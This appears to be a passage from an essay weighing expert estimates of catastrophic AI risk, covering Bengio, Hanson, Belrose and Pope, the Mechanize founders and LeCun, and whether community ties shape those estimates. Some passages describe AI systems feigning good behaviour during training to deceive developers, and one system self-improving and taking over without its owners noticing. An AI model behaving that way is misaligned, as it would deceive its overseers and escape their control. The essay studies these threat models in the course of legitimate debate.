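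A person's estimate of catastrophic risk can rise greatly when they expect human-level AI sooner, even if their view of the danger stays the same. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if human-level AI arrives. If they think it has a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years, they would estimate the risk over that period at 1%. If they instead think it has a 90% chance of arriving by then, their estimate becomes 18%. In 2023 Bengio put the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" at about 20%, according to a quotation on the If Anyone Builds It page.

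His account suggests that the evidence persuaded him and that he used the communities' arguments to interpret it. The timing makes simple social influence less likely, since he had known Krueger for about a decade and Russell's book for about four years before he changed his mind. He read more about AI safety only after he had become concerned and signed an open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. But someone who had never come across the idea of losing control of AI could have watched the same progress and felt only delight.

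Hinton and Bengio, who are old colleagues, were not independent of each other either. Bengio credits a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023 with explaining why human-level machines would soon become superhuman. Bengio adds that speech carries about 39 bits a second. At that speed, a person would need around 13,000 years to read out a network with a trillion 16-bit internal values, while computers can copy one very quickly. Both men find the argument convincing, but their agreement shouldn't count as two separate discoveries.

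Bengio had strong motives to conclude that AI does not pose a catastrophic risk. He told Time that coming to worry about it was like learning you had been building a bomb when you thought you had been acting well all your life. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he would really like somebody to convince him not to worry. Wishful thinking is therefore an unlikely source of his alarm, although a famous scientist who issues a warning also gains an audience and a new role.

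He has since become more hopeful. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. His nonprofit LawZero is working on what he calls Scientist AI, which would try to understand the world without acting in it. In the Obsolete interview he had separated this technical problem from the social problem that someone may ignore a safe method because it is slower or more expensive. Technical progress could therefore leave his overall estimate fairly high. LawZero's early funders included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, so he counts as an outsider when he changed his mind in 2023, but much less clearly in what he has said since.

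### Robin Hanson

Hanson had heard Yudkowsky's case. They wrote the blog Overcoming Bias together, and in 2008 they debated there at length whether one AI system could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world.

Hanson thinks this sudden scenario is very unlikely because innovation usually comes from many small improvements in many places, which competitors copy. In his 2023 essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he writes that one system would have to find a way to improve much faster than all its rivals, across a wide range of tasks, without its owners noticing or stopping it, and its goals would have to become murderous along the way. People in the effective altruism movement probably knew about the essay, since a member shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum the day it appeared, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki.

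Hanson's low estimate also depends on what he counts as doom. He regards advanced AI systems as humanity's descendants and expects them to differ from us and eventually overtake us, just as later generations have always changed the world their ancestors knew. Someone who made the same forecast but saw the machines as strangers might call it a permanent loss of human control. Hanson could therefore belong in either column of the table, depending on the survey question. In recent years he has written more about falling birth rates and cultural decline than about AI, and he still doubts that a sudden takeover is likely.

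### Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope

Belrose worked on understanding the internals of language models at the research group EleutherAI, and Pope wrote about alignment on LessWrong. They dispute a different step in the argument. *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. Their main reason is that developers can inspect and adjust every number inside a neural network and run it as many times as they like, which no parent or government can do with a person. Training changes all those numbers in whatever direction improves the system's behaviour, so Belrose and Pope expect it to shape a system's goals far more reliably than reward and punishment shape ours.

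Krueger takes nearly the opposite view. He says researchers still don't understand how existing systems work, despite thousands of papers, because developers grow these systems through training instead of building them. Both sides can be right about the facts, since anyone with access to a network can read all its numbers but almost no one can say what most of them do. The two sides disagree about whether developers need that understanding to control a system's goals.

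In 2024 Belrose and Pope criticised a common argument for expecting AI systems to deceive their developers. On this argument, many possible goals would lead a system to behave well in training only as a strategy, and few would lead it to behave well sincerely, so a trained system will probably be a deceiver. They replied that the same kind of counting would show that neural networks never learn anything useful, because there are vastly more ways to fit the training examples and fail on new ones than to fit both, yet networks regularly succeed on new examples. This is a good reason to distrust the counting, but it doesn't show that training will produce the right goals, which depends on what training favours.

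Their 1% estimate dates from before developers routinely let models work for hours as agents, so it is weak evidence of what either would say now.

### The founders of Mechanize

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked at Epoch, a research group that Open Philanthropy funded to study trends in AI. In April 2025 they announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. It builds environments in which AI systems practise tasks. People in AI safety who had thought of Epoch as an ally were furious.

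The three founders emphasise different points. Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 understood human values much better than older warnings had led people to expect. He also thinks that AI systems with different goals would usually find that trade and law take fewer resources than war. Erdil has argued that full automation is probably decades away, because models lack many abilities that jobs require and because AI researchers, human or artificial, need huge amounts of computing power for experiments. Besiroglu, who appeared with him on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, also expected AI to transform the world through broad economic growth rather than a sudden explosion inside one laboratory.

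In November 2025 they published *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They complain that the book's theory makes no clear predictions about AI systems before the disaster, so no observation today could count against it. Later events are more relevant to Erdil's dates than to this complaint. By September 2026 Axios was describing a year of "breathtaking leaps" in AI's autonomy and its ability to speed up AI research.

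Mechanize's founders now have money at stake. A sponsor's notice in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (2026) advertises software engineering jobs at the company paying $300,000 to $400,000 a year, and calls alignment perhaps the most important issue of our time. But Barnett published his doubts before the company existed, so it can't have been the original source of those doubts.

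These six people show that someone can spend years among rationalists and effective altruists, learn their arguments thoroughly and still reject them. They also show that a community can lose its dissenters. A survey of safety organisations in 2024 could have included the three who then worked at Epoch, but the same survey today would miss them because they have left.

### Yann LeCun and the limits of expertise

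LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton in Toronto, and the two shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio. LeCun led AI research at Meta for a decade, then left to start his own company. If technical knowledge determined people's estimates of catastrophic risk, those of LeCun, Hinton and Bengio should be close together.

Lists of p(doom) figures usually give LeCun's as less than 0.01%. Hinton's independent figure is at least 5,000 times as high. In 2024 LeCun told *The Wall Street Journal* that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." He doesn't think language models can reach human-level intelligence, and he sees no reason why an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone unless people built it to. He expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. Hinton summarises LeCun's view as "we'll build them to be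 obedient".

Bengio has tried to narrow his disagreement with LeCun. According to GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks*, he says they agree that an existential threat is possible but differ over when it might arise and whether industry can contain it. That still leaves plenty to disagree about, because knowing how to train a neural network is little help in predicting how companies will behave under competition or what goals future AI systems will have.

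### Do low estimates have social causes too?

Defenders of high estimates often respond to the charge of groupthink by arguing that colleagues, careers and intellectual fashions also influence mainstream AI researchers, and may have kept their estimates low.

Krueger says that for most of his time in the field, extinction was a taboo topic and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. Bengio told University Affairs, in *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*, that many people were worried but kept quiet for fear of being judged. He also told Obsolete that some colleagues dislike the subject because nobody can simulate it the way climate scientists simulate the climate. A norm against speculation serves researchers well in most of their work, but it makes them treat a danger with no data as if it were small. Krueger was Bengio's student, so their accounts are not independent,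 and both want other researchers to be more worried.

Money and pride can have the same effect. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at zero, and Hinton says Huang has a large financial interest in fast progress. Bengio thinks researchers find comfort in reassuring arguments because they want to see their work as good. segyges, a blogger who argues against both predictions of doom and a pause in AI development, has compiled a "canon" of sceptical essays, which newcomers could absorb just as others absorb the Sequences.

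AI Impacts' surveys offer a rough test of whether the taboo changed what researchers believed or only what they said, because respondents didn't have to defend their answers to colleagues. The median researcher put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in 2016, when the subject was still taboo by Krueger's account, and at 5% again in 2023, after Hinton and Bengio had made it respectable. It seems more likely that researchers were worried and hid it than that they weren't worried. However, the taboo may have kept them from thinking about the question, in which case their 5% was never a considered view.

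The reply is partly right, but it doesn't make the high estimates more credible. If safety researchers influence one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, even if sceptics influence one another too. We can't assume that the two errors cancel, because nobody knows how large either is. The reply does show that a low estimate isn't a neutral default and needs justification too. After getting to know AI researchers, Krueger and Holden Karnofsky both concluded that the field had hardly studied the question.

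### Why famous exceptions can't measure the effect

Belonging to these communities can be strongly connected with high estimates even if there are many exceptions. The examples of Hinton and Bengio therefore don't prove that the communities don't matter, nor does Hanson's example prove that their arguments fail. In a made-up example, 80% of 1,000 researchers inside the communities give high estimates, as do 5% of 10,000 outside. Insiders are then 16 times as likely to give high estimates, but 200 of them don't, and 500 outsiders do. Those outsiders are more than a third of everyone with a high estimate.

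We also hear about exceptions because they are surprising. It is news when a Nobel laureate fears his own invention or a former ally of the safety movement sets out to automate every job. Hanania points out that in one survey, experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.1% to 100% and were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a reader can find a prominent expert who supports almost any estimate.

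Campaigners also choose which experts to name. The page for If Anyone Builds It lists distinguished scientists who fear catastrophe, and all the researchers it quotes signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Krueger initiated. LeCun isn't among them. The page also puts Hinton and Bengio beside Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano, whose careers involved the rationalist and effective altruist communities, so a reader can't tell from it how many of the opinions came from outside those communities.

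Hinton is a counterexample to the claim that only rationalists and effective altruists fear AI, and Hanson is a counterexample to the claim that anyone who understands the argument will accept it. These exceptions don't show how much the communities usually change people's minds. To estimate that, a researcher would need a list of people drawn up before anyone knew their answers, such as every student who entered Bengio's laboratory in a given year, and would have to ask each of them what they had read, whom they had talked to and what they think now. The list might include Krueger, along with many people whom no journalist has ever asked for an estimate.
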